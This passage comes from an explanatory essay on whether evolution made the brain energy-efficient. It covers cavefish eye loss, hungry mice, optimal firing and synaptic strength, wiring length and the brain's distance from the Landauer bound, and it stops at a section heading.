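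Lynch and his colleagues have applied the same reasoning to energy. Adding one letter of useless DNA uses about 100 molecules of ATP, according to *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* (2022). Building an *E. coli* cell takes about 10^10, so the extra letter reduces fitness by about one part in a hundred million. This is just enough for selection to act on in bacteria with an Ne of 100 million. In a yeast cell, which is about a hundred times larger, the effect of the same letter is mostly too small for selection to act on. Duplicating a whole gene uses more energy, and Schavemaker and Lynch report that in yeast every such duplication uses enough for selection to oppose it. In the worm *C. elegans* and the plant *Arabidopsis*, many genes can be duplicated without selection opposing it.

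The smallest energy saving that selection can act on therefore differs between brains. A blowfly's retina uses an estimated 8% of the fly's resting energy. If the fly's Ne is a million, selection can act on savings as small as about 0.0006% of the retina's energy, while the limit for a human brain is some 40 times larger. On these grounds, an insect is more likely than a human to have a nervous system close to its constrained optimum. The human brain may still benefit from refinements that evolved in larger populations, because it inherited most of its cellular machinery from much earlier animals.

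Drift can let a lot of waste persist if each source of waste is small. A thousand features that each waste 0.01% of the brain's energy would together waste 10%, and selection would have little power to remove any one of them. Mutations that damage an efficient mechanism are probably more common than mutations that improve it, so small sources of waste should tend to accumulate.

A single feature that wastes 10% of the brain's energy has an s of 0.02, which is 400 times the threshold. If one mutation could remove the waste without doing harm, selection would very probably have removed it. So when a large waste persists, either it brings some benefit or no small available change would get rid of it. Drift also can't explain a gap as large as the hundred-million-fold one that Levy and Calvert estimated between the energy a neuron uses to compute and the physical minimum, because nearly all of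 that energy would have to consist of tiny, separately removable wastes.

### Blind cavefish

The calculation shows that selection could have acted on the brain's energy use. Biologists have looked for evidence that it did in animals that stopped needing a part of their nervous system that uses a lot of energy. The usual example is the Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*. Several cave populations have lost their eyes but can still interbreed with the river form, which has normal eyes.

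Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, calculated how much energy the river form uses for vision. They based this on the oxygen that the eyes and the visual parts of the brain consumed, according to National Geographic's *How This Cave-Dwelling Fish Lost Its Eyes to Evolution* (2015). Vision accounted for 15% of resting metabolism in a 1-gram fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, whose eyes and brain are smaller relative to its body. If fitness rises in proportion to energy saved, losing the whole visual system in the dark would give an s of 0.05 to 0.15. Cave populations may have an Ne of only 200, but even the lower estimate of s is 20 times the resulting drift threshold of 0.0025.

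Charles Darwin instead attributed the loss of eyes to disuse, because he found it hard to imagine how useless eyes could harm an animal living in darkness. He thought that offspring could inherit the effects of not using an organ. Modern biologists reject that mechanism but keep a version of the idea, in which mutations that damage the eyes accumulate by chance because selection no longer removes them. Moran's measurements undermine Darwin's reason, since a useless eye does harm its owner if food is short, but they don't show that this harm is why the eyes disappeared.

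Fish in an isolated cave could have lost their eyes through disuse alone in the time since they separated from surface fish. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* (Culver, Kowalko and Pipan, 2023) gives a formula for the chance that a harmless but disabling mutation has become fixed in a gene after a given number of generations. That chance is 80–85%, using the paper's mutation rate of 1 in 100,000 per gene per generation and one recent estimate that the cave and surface fish separated 161,000 to 191,000 generations ago.

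But many caves are not isolated, and sighted fish bring in working eye genes. In *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) modelled a cave population with selection, immigration and mutation in each generation. Without selection, a gene variant for blindness can become the majority only if immigration is no more frequent than mutation. Most of their examples use a mutation rate of one in a million, which would allow a cave with a thousand fish about one immigrant every thousand generations. More immigration would keep the population sighted unless blindness brought an advantage. For *Astyanax*, they estimate that s would have to be at least 0.005 and perhaps as high as 0.5. The energy saving falls within that range, so it might have been enough by itself, depending on how many sighted fish came in.

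The model applies to any advantage of blindness, and saving energy is only one possibility. The gene *sonic hedgehog* is more active in cavefish embryos than in surface fish embryos. Raising its activity in the laboratory produces more taste buds and larger jaws but also makes the eyes degenerate. Selection for finding food in the dark could therefore have removed the eyes as a side effect. The evidence for this is mixed. *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae are independent from eye loss* (Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues, 2014) reports that when cave and surface fish were crossed, young hybrids with smaller eyes were no better at catching prey in the dark.

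There is also reason to doubt that energy was the main cause of eye loss. Cavefish embryos still start to build eyes, and their retinas go on producing new cells that then die, so the fish probably save little energy during development. The savings would have to come later, from not maintaining a working eye. Charles Breder, who studied these fish in their caves in the 1940s, doubted that they were short of food. Culver and colleagues reply that conditions may have been different when the fish first arrived, and that food is effectively scarce in the dark because it is hard to find.

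*Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* raises a similar doubt about another group, cave fish that have lost their eyes but still sense their surroundings by generating electric fields. Generating these fields can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy budget. The researchers infer that the fish must have enough food, and that they lost their eyes by neutral change. The inference is weak, because an electric sense that finds food can bring in at least as much energy as it uses, while an eye in the dark uses energy and provides no benefit.

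Researchers have moved away from disuse as the whole explanation for eye loss. The physiologist Nicolas Rohner says in Knowable Magazine's *how the cavefish lost its eyes* that most people now agree losing unused eyes must have some advantage. Culver and colleagues think that selection and neutral mutation probably both contributed, and complain that most studies test for only one of them. The case for some advantage is strong where sighted fish keep arriving, but it is unproven, though plausible, that the advantage was saving energy.

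The same fish also save energy in another way. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, found that surface fish raise their metabolism during the day, even when kept in constant darkness, and that cavefish from the Pachón cave do not. This saves the cavefish 27% of their energy when each form lives under its natural lighting. The loss of the rhythm fits selection for saving energy, but the rhythm could also have decayed through disuse in the constant darkness of the cave.

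Even if saving energy did drive the loss of eyes, that would support step 2 much more than step 4. It would show that selection removes neural tissue that uses energy and brings no benefit, but not that a river fish's eye does its job with as little energy as possible.

### A small-brained island animal

*Myotragus balearicus* was a goat-like animal that lived on Majorca and Menorca until people arrived a few thousand years ago. Its ancestors had been isolated there for about five million years, with limited food and no mammalian predators. *Reduction of Brain and Sense Organs in the Fossil Insular Bovid Myotragus* (Meike Köhler and Salvador Moyà-Solà, 2004) reported that its brain was about half the size expected for a related mainland animal of the same weight, and that its eyes were smaller too.

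The reduction in brain size seen in the island fossils has been attributed to selection for saving energy where, without predators, a large brain was no longer worth the energy it used. The explanation is reasonable, but island life changed two things at once. Scarce food meant that maintaining brain tissue reduced the number of offspring by more, and the absence of predators made sharp senses less useful. We can't tell from the fossils how much each contributed, or how much of the reduction was simply decay that selection no longer prevented.

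### Hungry mice

Researchers can change an animal's food supply while keeping other conditions the same. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (2022), Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues fed male mice less for two to three weeks, until they weighed 15% less than normal. They then recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the mice watched films of natural scenes. The mice had eaten their fill shortly before the recordings, so the results reflect long-term food shortage rather than momentary hunger.

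The currents that excite these neurons were 29% smaller in the underfed mice, and pumping the ions back took 29% less ATP. The neurons still fired as often as before, because their resting voltage had moved closer to the level that triggers a spike and a given current changed their voltage more. These changes also amplified random fluctuations in voltage. Each neuron normally responds best to edges at a particular angle, but in the underfed mice it fired in response to a 32% broader range of angles.

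The loss of precision affected behaviour. The researchers trained mice to escape from water by swimming towards one striped pattern and away from another. Underfed mice did as well as the others when the angles of the stripes differed by 10 degrees, but worse when they differed by 7.5. Fat tissue releases a hormone called leptin, which falls as an animal loses fat. Giving underfed mice leptin restored their neurons' precision without extra food.

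A hormone controls the energy saving, which suggests an evolved response to scarcity, though the experiment observed changes within a lifetime, not evolution. The experiment also shows that a well-fed mouse uses more energy on vision than it needs to keep its neurons firing. The extra energy makes its vision more precise, and the mouse loses some of that precision when food runs short.

Females responded differently. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2024) reported that the same weight loss reduced energy use in the visual cortex by 24% in males and by a statistically insignificant 12% in females. Leptin fell by 72% in males and by 28% in females, and the fall in females was again not significant. Food restriction may still reduce energy use in the female visual cortex, but by less than in males. The brain is evidently only one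 of several places where a hungry animal can cut its energy use, and earlier studies found that female mice cut back more on reproduction.

Fruit flies provide more direct evidence that the brain's energy use affects survival. Padamsey and colleagues cite work showing that starving flies shut down the pathways that form long-term memories. When experimenters switched those pathways back on, the flies formed these memories again but died sooner.

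### How animals pay for larger brains

Brains use a lot of energy, so an animal with an unusually large one has to get that energy from somewhere. In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, that humans offset the energy used by a larger brain by having a smaller gut. Human resting metabolism seemed normal for a mammal of our size, yet our brains are much larger than expected and our guts smaller. They argued that a better diet allowed the gut to shrink, and that the energy it no longer used went to the brain.

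The expensive-tissue hypothesis predicts that species with large brains for their size should have small guts. Ana Navarrete and colleagues tested this in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (2011), using organ measurements from 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After adjusting for fat-free body mass, they found no trade-off between the brain and the gut or any other organ that uses a lot of energy. Studies of birds and bats also found no trade-off with the gut, although large-brained birds tended to have smaller flight muscles.

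Large-brained animals may instead use more energy overall. A 1989 analysis of mammals found no correlation between brain size and metabolic rate after accounting for body weight. Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik (2006) later found a positive correlation with more data and better methods, so the question is not settled. The lack of a simple pattern doesn't show that brains need little energy, because species may meet that need in different ways. One may use less energy for its gut, another may use less for muscle or reproduction, and a third may eat more. A comparison that tests only one of these will miss the others.

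Humans seem to have eaten more. Herman Pontzer and colleagues (2016), in *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history*, measured total daily energy use in humans and other great apes. After adjusting for body size, humans used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos. A 20-watt human brain uses about 410 kilocalories a day. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size, so if it uses energy at the same rate per gram, ours uses roughly 275 kilocalories a day more. The extra 400 kilocalories could supply that and leave some for other things, such as having children more often.

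This history makes sense because selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and a brain that uses less energy is only one way to do that. Schavemaker and Lynch calculate a trait's net advantage as its benefit minus the disadvantage of the energy it uses. Suppose a mutation raises the energy use of a human-sized brain by 5%, which adds 1% to the body's resting energy use and, by itself, would reduce the number of offspring by about 1%. If the improved brain also helps the animal find enough extra food to raise that number by 3%, the net advantage is about 2%, and the mutation spreads. Selection keeps favouring increases in the brain's energy use until the next increase would lose as many offspring as it gains.

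A brain at that point need not process the most bits per joule. Sterling and Laughlin's rule is that energy use rises faster than the information rate, so a slower brain would often process more bits per joule. But the animal might miss food or lose offspring to predators, and those losses might outweigh the energy saved. Selection for lower energy use acts most directly on mutations that reduce the energy needed for a task without changing performance.

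## Do neurons and circuits match the designs that energy saving predicts?

Selection was strong enough to favour many of the mutations that could save energy, but we can't infer from this how close real neurons came to the best reachable design. Neuroscientists test this by calculating which design would use energy best and comparing it with the neurons and circuits found in animals.

Such a test starts from an objective, a quantity that the design supposedly maximises, such as bits per joule. The researcher builds a mathematical model of a neuron or circuit, keeping most of its biology as it is in the animal, then varies one property, such as the strength of a synapse, and calculates the objective at each setting. If the animal's own setting is close to the best one, the result supports the idea that selection favoured the objective. *Jointly efficient encoding and decoding in neural populations*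 describes a common version, in which the modeller looks for the neural code that carries the most information about a stimulus when every spike uses a certain amount of energy.

In *Optimization principles, revisited*, the physicist William Bialek (2026) argues that a claim of optimality needs a stated measure, a stated set of alternatives, a theory of what stops the objective from growing without limit, and a measurement of the objective in the animal. Ideally, the theory also makes a prediction that a separate experiment can check. Few of the energy studies meet all these conditions.

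### How many neurons should be active at once?

In 1996 William Levy, who later worked with Calvert, and Robert Baxter derived a prediction about how often neurons should fire. They divided time into short windows and treated each neuron as either active or silent in each window. Let p be the fraction of neurons that are active. If neurons fire independently, each carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

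bits per window. This quantity, called entropy, measures how unpredictable the neuron is. It is zero for a neuron that never fires or always fires, and it peaks at one bit when p is 0.5. If information were all that mattered, half of the neurons should be active at any time.

Now suppose that a silent neuron uses one unit of energy per window and an active one uses r units. The average energy per neuron is

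E(p) = (1 − p) + rp = 1 + (r − 1)p

The best p makes H(p)/E(p) as large as possible. At that point the ratio has a slope of zero, so H′(p)E(p) = H(p)E′(p). The slope of H is log₂[(1 − p)/p] and the slope of E is r − 1, which gives

log₂[(1 − p)/p] × [1 + (r − 1)p] = (r − 1) × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

When we multiply out both sides, the terms containing (r − 1)p log₂ p cancel. What remains simplifies to log₂ p = r log₂(1 − p), or

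p = (1 − p)^r

An event of probability q carries −log₂ q bits, so rare events carry more information than common ones. At the optimum, spikes are just rare enough that an active window, which uses r times as much energy as a silent one, also carries r times as much information.

| r | Best fraction active | Bits per neuron | Energy per neuron | Bits per unit of energy | Bits per unit of energy with half the neurons active |
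|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 2.5 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 4.3 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

With r at 10, a neuron at the optimum carries 0.65 bits. To send the same information, the brain would need about one and a half times as many neurons as it would with half of them active, but it would still use 30% less energy. The calculation leaves out the space the extra neurons take up and the energy needed to grow them.

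Neurons in the cortex are silent most of the time. In *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses*, Harris, Engl and colleagues (2019) assume that these neurons fire about 4 times a second on average. They divide time into windows of 3 milliseconds, roughly how long a neuron needs before it can fire again, so a neuron is active in 1.2% of windows.

Whether 1.2% is the best value depends on r, which we can estimate from the share of energy that goes to signalling. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* (Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston, 2013) puts that share at 20–60% for the whole brain. If the same range holds for a cortical neuron, r lies between about 22 and 126. The formula then gives a best rate of 33 spikes a second at the low end and 9 at the high end, so real neurons fire less than the formula predicts. They would still get 92% of the maximum bits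 per unit of energy if signalling took 60% of the energy, but only about half if it took 20%. A rate of 4 spikes a second would be optimal if signalling took about 80%.

The prediction is therefore right that firing should be sparse, and it explains why a cortex with half its neurons active would waste energy. The evidence can't show that the firing rate is at the most efficient level, partly because a wide range of rates is nearly as efficient. With r at 100, any activity level between 1.2% and 10% gives at least 87% of the maximum information per unit of energy. Sparse firing also has other advantages, such as reducing the overlap between patterns of activity, which makes them easier to store as separate memories.

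The calculation also assumes that neurons fire independently. Neurons that tend to fire together carry less information than the formula gives, so a cortex could have the ideal firing rate and still waste most of its spikes. *Minimum and maximum entropy distributions for binary systems with known means* (2012) reports that, in a broad class of systems made of on-off units, average activity and the correlations within pairs and even triplets of units are almost useless for testing whether a code is optimal.

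### Photoreceptors in four kinds of fly

Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, measured information and energy use in the same cells. They recorded from the photoreceptors (light-sensitive cells) of two fruit fly species and two larger, more active species, a blowfly and a fleshfly. They showed each cell the same randomly flickering light many times. They treated the part of the voltage that recurred on every repeat as signal and the rest as noise, and used the two to calculate the information rate in bits per second.

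The researchers calculated energy use from the membrane's voltage and electrical resistance. These show how many ions cross the membrane, and so how much ATP the sodium–potassium pump needs to send them back. For a blowfly photoreceptor in bright light, this method gave 7 × 10^9 ATP molecules a second. Measurements of the retina's oxygen consumption gave 6.5 × 10^9, so the method seems reliable.

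In the brightest light, photoreceptors carried about 200 bits a second in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, 510 in its relative *D. virilis*, 955 in the blowfly and 1,130 in the fleshfly. Across the four species, information rate rose about fivefold and energy use about 25-fold, so a bit took about five times as much energy in the large cells as in the smallest when each worked at its top rate. When a large cell carried information as slowly as a small one, the difference was about tenfold. Part of the reason is that every photoreceptor uses energy to stay ready to respond to light. In complete darkness it consumes about 20% of what it consumes in daylight, and this baseline consumption is greatest in the cells with the highest top rates.

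The physics of membranes explains most of the pattern. A fly's photoreceptor catches light with thousands of tiny membrane projections, each of which responds to one photon at a time. More projections make the signal less noisy but let in more ions. A faster response needs more open potassium channels, which increase the flow of ions even when the scene doesn't change. Niven and colleagues estimate that total energy use rises as roughly the 1.7th power of the information rate, though they call the figure preliminary because it is based on four species. The estimate is consistent with Sterling and Laughlin's rule that energy use rises faster than the information rate.

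An animal with more capacity than it needs therefore wastes a lot of energy, so selection should favor removing the excess. There are signs that this has happened in male blowflies, whose forward-facing photoreceptors, which receive light through the sharpest lenses, carry more information than those facing sideways and backwards.

But selection doesn't simply maximise bits per joule, or the fleshfly would have photoreceptors like a fruit fly's. Its photoreceptors use more energy, presumably because a fast, agile flier needs better vision. To say whether they are the best for a fleshfly, we would have to know how many more offspring it gains from an extra hundred bits a second. Bialek raises the same difficulty about the cells that detect single photons. Researchers can estimate how much energy these cells use but can't yet express their benefit to the animal in the same units. The mice studied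 by Padamsey and colleagues weakened their synapses when food ran short, which also suggests that energy efficiency isn't all that matters. Scarcity makes each molecule of ATP more valuable but doesn't change how many molecules a bit requires, so an animal that always maximised bits per ATP would have no reason to respond this way.

Niven and colleagues measured a trade-off but did not test whether photoreceptors divide their energy in the best way between reducing noise and responding quickly. An experiment they describe comes closer to such a test. Fruit flies have a potassium channel called Shaker that closes again soon after it opens. When researchers deleted it by mutation, more ions flowed across the resting membrane and the photoreceptors used more ATP per bit of information. This shows that the normal fly uses less energy per bit than one of many possible alternatives.

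### A synapse near its most efficient strength

One test of this kind looked at the timing of ion channels, and the rat axons whose spikes used only 1.3 times the minimum for sodium and potassium currents passed it. Harris and colleagues applied the same method to the strength of the synapses that connect the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, to cells in the visual cortex. Each thalamic neuron has only a weak influence on a cortical cell, which receives input from many others. A stronger synapse would pass on the neuron's message more reliably, but it would let in more sodium for the cell to pump out.

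They first built a detailed computer model of a cortical cell and gave it random background input through about 2,300 synapses from other cortical cells and 470 from the thalamus. They then varied the strength of all the thalamic synapses from 0 to 9.6 times normal and measured how much information the cell's spikes carried about the spikes of a single thalamic neuron. Energy use rose roughly in proportion to synaptic strength, while information rose and then levelled off. The cell transmitted the most information per unit of energy, measured in bits per ATP, when the synapses were at normal strength. Very weak synapses wasted energy because they seldom affected the output, and very strong ones wasted it because they carried little extra information.

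Synapses 20% stronger than normal would carry about 16% more information, so the normal strength does not maximise information. They would also use roughly 20% more energy, so bits per ATP would fall by only about 3%. As with firing rates, settings near the optimum are almost as efficient as the optimum.

Harris and colleagues next repeated the test on six living cells in slices of rat brain. They stimulated a thalamic axon, recorded the cell's response, and then used an electrode to imitate synapses with between a tenth and three times the normal strength. Bits per ATP again peaked near the normal strength. They tried most of the other strengths on only three to five cells, and they do not claim that the peak is exactly at the normal strength.

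A more serious weakness of the slice experiment is that, in the living cells, the information itself was also greatest near the normal strength. The recordings therefore can't show whether the synapse evolved to save energy or to carry as much information as possible. Harris and colleagues think the results differed from the model because they had to inject the whole current into the cell body, whereas real synapses lie out on the cell's branches. Their earlier study of the synapse between the eye and the thalamus gives better evidence. There, larger currents than normal carried more information but fewer bits per ATP, as expected if the synapse evolved for energy efficiency rather than maximum information.

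The best synaptic strength also depends on what else stays fixed. When the researchers removed inhibition, the input that makes a cell less likely to fire, the peak in the model moved from 1 to 0.8. A test that varies only synaptic strength can show that changing strength alone would not help, but it can't rule out that changing inhibition and synapses together would work better than changing either alone.

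Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Coding and Energy Efficiency Are Promoted by Balanced Excitatory and Inhibitory Synaptic Currents*, varied the proportion of excitatory to inhibitory neurons in a simulated network of 250 and estimated its energy use by counting spikes. At one balance, the network carried both the most information and the most information per unit of energy. Because the two peaks coincide, we can't tell from the balance which objective selection favoured. The model is also much simpler than a cortex. Every neuron connects to every other, and the modellers chose synapse strengths partly to keep the currents within a workable range. A best balance plausibly exists, but we can't conclude from this model that the cortex, where 70–80% of neurons are excitatory, has it.

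Harris and colleagues also point out that a brain can't keep every synapse at its most efficient strength, because it stores memories by making some synapses stronger than others. They suggest that synapses are efficient on average. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because a single inefficient synapse is no longer evidence against it.

### Does the brain keep its wiring as short as possible?

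Long axons have more membrane to keep charged, so a brain that saves energy should place connected parts close together. In the 1990s the philosopher Christopher Cherniak tested this on the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, many of them in clusters called ganglia. He treated the ganglia as 11 components in a row along the body. They could be arranged in about 40 million orders, and he found that the worm's actual order needs the least wiring.

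In 2006 Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag used more detailed data and got a different result. They kept the connections as they are in the animal and used a computer to search for better positions. They found that moving individual neurons would shorten the worm's wiring by 48%, and rearranging 95 areas of the macaque cortex would shorten its wiring by 32%. These results are compatible with Cherniak's, because he moved only whole ganglia, and a worm's ganglia can be in the best order even if many of its neurons are in poor positions.

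Kaiser and Hilgetag traced the extra length to long-distance connections. When they replaced these with short ones, signals had to pass through more neurons to get from one part of the network to another. The long connections therefore appear to be useful, since each intermediate neuron adds delay and can introduce errors. On this view, wire length isn't the only thing that matters. The explanation is fairly convincing, but it changes the objective after the original prediction failed.

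Alfonso Pérez-Escudero and colleagues (2009) asked whether neurons deviate in a predictable way from the positions that would minimize wire length. Moving a neuron away from its best position adds more wire if it has many connections. If selection favours short wiring but doesn't reach the minimum, the neurons furthest from their best positions should be those whose position affects wire length least. The team found this pattern in *C. elegans*, which is good evidence that wire length affected the worm's fitness, even if its wiring never reached an optimum.

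Population genetics gives a reason to expect such deviations. Suppose that a 10% deviation from the best value of some property of the human brain raises the brain's energy use by 1%. Near a smooth optimum, the loss grows with the square of the deviation, so a 1% deviation raises energy use by only 0.01%. That is below the cut-off for selection, which is about 0.025% for a human brain, so selection would bring the property close to its best value, and the property would then drift.

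The wiring studies measure wire length, not ATP use. Shorter wires also save space and deliver signals sooner, so they would be an advantage even if energy were unlimited.

### The choice of objective

In 1979 the evolutionary biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised the habit of explaining every feature of an organism as an adaptation. Their best-known example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the curved triangles between the rounded arches that support its dome. Any dome on such arches leaves these spaces, but the mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces for the pictures. A feature of the brain that saves energy could likewise be a by-product of something else.

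Gould and Lewontin also complained that when one adaptive explanation fails, biologists simply look for another. Neuroscientists have many to choose from. *Adaptation shapes the representational geometry in mouse V1* describes an artificial network trained to represent images accurately while using little metabolic energy. When one kind of image became common, the network responded less to images like it but distinguished them better, as neurons in the mouse visual cortex do. The paper notes that other theories of this adaptation start from different aims, such as removing redundancy, predicting what comes next or drawing attention to surprises. *Bayesian efficient coding* develops a general theory in which the modeller can choose almost any measure of how bad an error is. A researcher who tries enough objectives after seeing the data is likely to find one that the animal appears to optimise.

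Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith replied to such criticism in 1990. They argued that an optimality model assumes selection has found the best available design, and tests the researcher's ideas about the objective and the available designs, not whether organisms are optimal. A failed prediction is useful because it shows that at least one of those ideas is wrong. In Kaiser and Hilgetag's work, for example, the failure of the wiring prediction drew attention to the value of long connections.

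This defence of the method is sound, but it weakens the method's support for step 4 of the evolutionary argument. A study that assumes optimality to discover what selection favoured can't also be evidence that selection reached an optimum. To test whether it did, researchers need to fix the objective in advance and count a mismatch as evidence against optimality.

Some tests come close to this standard because they check a prediction about how a neuron will change. An efficient code should devote most of a neuron's limited range of responses to the stimuli that occur most often. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* describes a test on H1, a neuron in the fly's brain that responds to movement. When experimenters made the stimulus vary more widely, H1 spread its responses over a wider range of stimuli, and when they made it vary less, H1 became more sensitive within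 a narrower range. An accidental match is less likely because the experimenters changed the conditions and H1's responses changed as predicted in both directions. However, the experiment concerns how H1 encodes information, and the same change would be useful even if the fly had no need to save energy.

Harris and colleagues accept that the efficiency of the synapses they studied could be a side effect of selection for something else. They suggest comparing related species to see whether efficiency improves over evolutionary time. Such a comparison would help test this, especially if the species also differed in how easily they find food.

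### How surprising is a match?

Bialek treats Gould and Lewontin's argument as a caution that researchers can answer with calculations. He answers that a match between a real design and the predicted optimum means little unless near-optimal designs are rare. If most random designs would perform nearly as well as the best one, an animal can have a near-optimal design without selection.

The arrangement of photoreceptors in the retina shows why this matters. They form a regular grid in an insect's eye but are irregularly placed in a human eye. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, calculated how much information about natural scenes 1,141 receptors would capture in regular and irregular arrangements. The regular grid was always best, but scattering the receptors completely at random lost only a few per cent. The human arrangement being within a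 few per cent of the optimum is therefore no evidence that selection arranged the receptors carefully. Cherniak's result is more impressive because an order chosen at random would have had only a one in 40 million chance of being the best.

We can also compare a neuron's performance with the best possible. Bialek and his colleagues calculated the smallest movement a fly could detect, given the blur of its lenses and the noise in its photoreceptors. For about the first 30 milliseconds after an image moves, H1 performs within a factor of two of that limit. Many designs would do far worse, so this is stronger evidence of good design than a peak in a model. But the limit applies only to accuracy, and H1 could reach it while using a great deal of energy.

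Wiktor Młynarski and colleagues (2021) turned the comparison with random designs into a statistical test. They give every possible setting of a system a score U for how well it meets the objective, and assume that the probability of finding an animal with that setting is proportional to e^(βU). If β is zero, the objective has no influence and all settings are equally likely. As β grows, the settings near the best one become more likely. Researchers can estimate β from measurements of real neurons and check whether they can rule out zero.

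This method estimates how strongly an objective seems to have shaped a system, rather than asking whether the system is optimal, and it accounts for how easily a random design would have done as well. That makes it better than judging by eye whether a neuron lies close to a peak. It doesn't solve the problem of coincidence, because a high β for energy efficiency could still arise if selection favoured something that usually goes with it, such as short wiring that makes signalling faster.

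*Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* recommends a more modest conclusion from a match. If a model optimised for a task develops a feature found in the animal, that is a good reason to think the feature helps with the task, but it doesn't show whether the animal as a whole has the best possible design.

### Equally good designs

The number of ion channels in a neuron and the strength of the same synapse can vary a lot between healthy animals. Bauer and colleagues show that this variation isn't necessarily evidence against precise optimisation, because animals that don't have the best values can still be close to the optimum. In each of the five systems they examined, including the retina, a developing fly embryo and a small circuit of neurons in the crab, some combinations of properties could change a great deal with hardly any effect on performance.

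Bauer and colleagues measured how well each system did its job, but not how much energy it used. Michael Deistler and colleagues (2022) studied energy use in a model of the circuit that produces a rhythm in the crab's stomach. They searched for combinations of channels and synapses that reproduce the rhythm recorded in real crabs. Circuits with almost the same rhythm could use very different amounts of energy, so there was room for selection to reduce energy use. But even among low-energy circuits, the numbers of channels and the strengths of synapses varied widely.

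When many combinations are equally good, an animal that differs from a model's single best design may be just as efficient, so a mismatch in one property is weak evidence of waste. A match in one property is also weak evidence of efficiency, because the animal may waste energy through another property that the researcher held fixed. To test the crab properly, researchers would have to measure the channels in real animals and check whether their circuits use energy at the low end of the range.

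Newer models of learning don't fill this gap. *Constrained Hebbian learning supports efficient representational allocation under structural constraints* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) compared several learning rules for artificial networks. A rule based on strengthening connections between units that are active together often kept less unnecessary information about the network's input. The paper describes its measure as a stand-in for resource use, not a direct measure of biological energy use, and makes no comparison with an animal.

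### The biology that every test holds fixed

These tests vary synapse strength, the number and timing of ion channels, firing rate or cell position, but all the designs they compare use ions for signaling and ATP for energy. A good match can therefore support only the claim that the brain is near the best design possible within those constraints.

Tests of bits per joule can't detect an increase that multiplies every use of energy by the same factor. Each test looks for the setting x that maximizes I(x)/E(x), where I is information and E is energy. If every use of energy became k times as large, the ratio would fall by a factor of k at every setting, but the best setting would stay the same. Levy and Baxter's formula includes energy only through r, the ratio of an active neuron's energy use to a silent one's. If both used a million times as much energy, the best fraction of active neurons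 wouldn't change.

The thalamic synapse result also doesn't show how close the brain is to the physical minimum. Harris and colleagues calculated ATP use from the pump's real rate of three sodium ions per molecule. If the pump needed a thousand molecules of ATP to move the same three ions, bits per joule in their model would still peak at the synapse's normal strength. The same limitation applies to Levy and Calvert's prediction of how many synapses a neuron should have, which also came from maximising bits per joule. A brain could pass all of these tests whether it used twice the physical minimum energy or a hundred million times that minimum.

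## How far above the thermodynamic minimum does the brain run?

Most researchers measure how far the brain is from a physical limit using the Landauer bound, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The bound is kT ln 2, which is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature (310 kelvin).

*Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) takes the energy supplied by one molecule of ATP to be 9.78 × 10^-20 joules, a figure measured in brain tissue. This is 33 times the thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit. Lower estimates of the energy per molecule give about 28 times. Even a cell that erased one bit with one molecule of ATP would therefore use about 30 times the minimum.

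A 20-watt brain running at the thermodynamic minimum would erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. With 86 billion neurons and about 8,000 synapses per neuron, that is about ten million bits a second at each synapse. But a synapse receives only about one signal a second, according to a calculation that *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) attributes to the physicist Karlheinz Meier. Each signal would therefore have to erase millions of bits for the brain as a whole to be at the minimum.

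### Energy per bit in real neurons

Simon Laughlin and colleagues made the best-known estimate in 1998, from blowfly eyes. *Brain activity and cognition* reports that they found that sending one bit of visual information across a single chemical synapse takes about 10^4 molecules of ATP, which is roughly 3 × 10^5 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. For the electrical signal of a whole cell, they estimated 10^6 to 10^7 molecules per bit, partly because a cell may combine many noisy synapses that carry much the same message.

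Other figures for whole cells are similar. *Energy and information in Hodgkin-Huxley neurons* (2012) cites 9 × 10^5 to 3 × 10^6 molecules per bit for spikes in the blowfly retina. For the blowfly photoreceptors that Niven and colleagues studied, dividing energy use by information rate in bright light gives about 7 × 10^6 molecules per bit.

The table compares two of these figures with the energy used by single events in the brain. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) gives the number of ATP molecules for each event.

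| What uses the energy | ATP molecules | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One bit sent through a fly's synapse | 10^4 | 3 × 10^5 |
| One signal received at a synapse in the brain | 1.6 × 10^5 | 5 × 10^6 |
| One bit in a blowfly photoreceptor's voltage | 7 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^8 |
| One spike | 3.8 × 10^8 | 10^10 |

The second and fourth rows give energy per event, and an event may carry several bits or a fraction of one. Even so, all of these figures are more than 100,000 times the bound.

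### Levy and Calvert's energy audit

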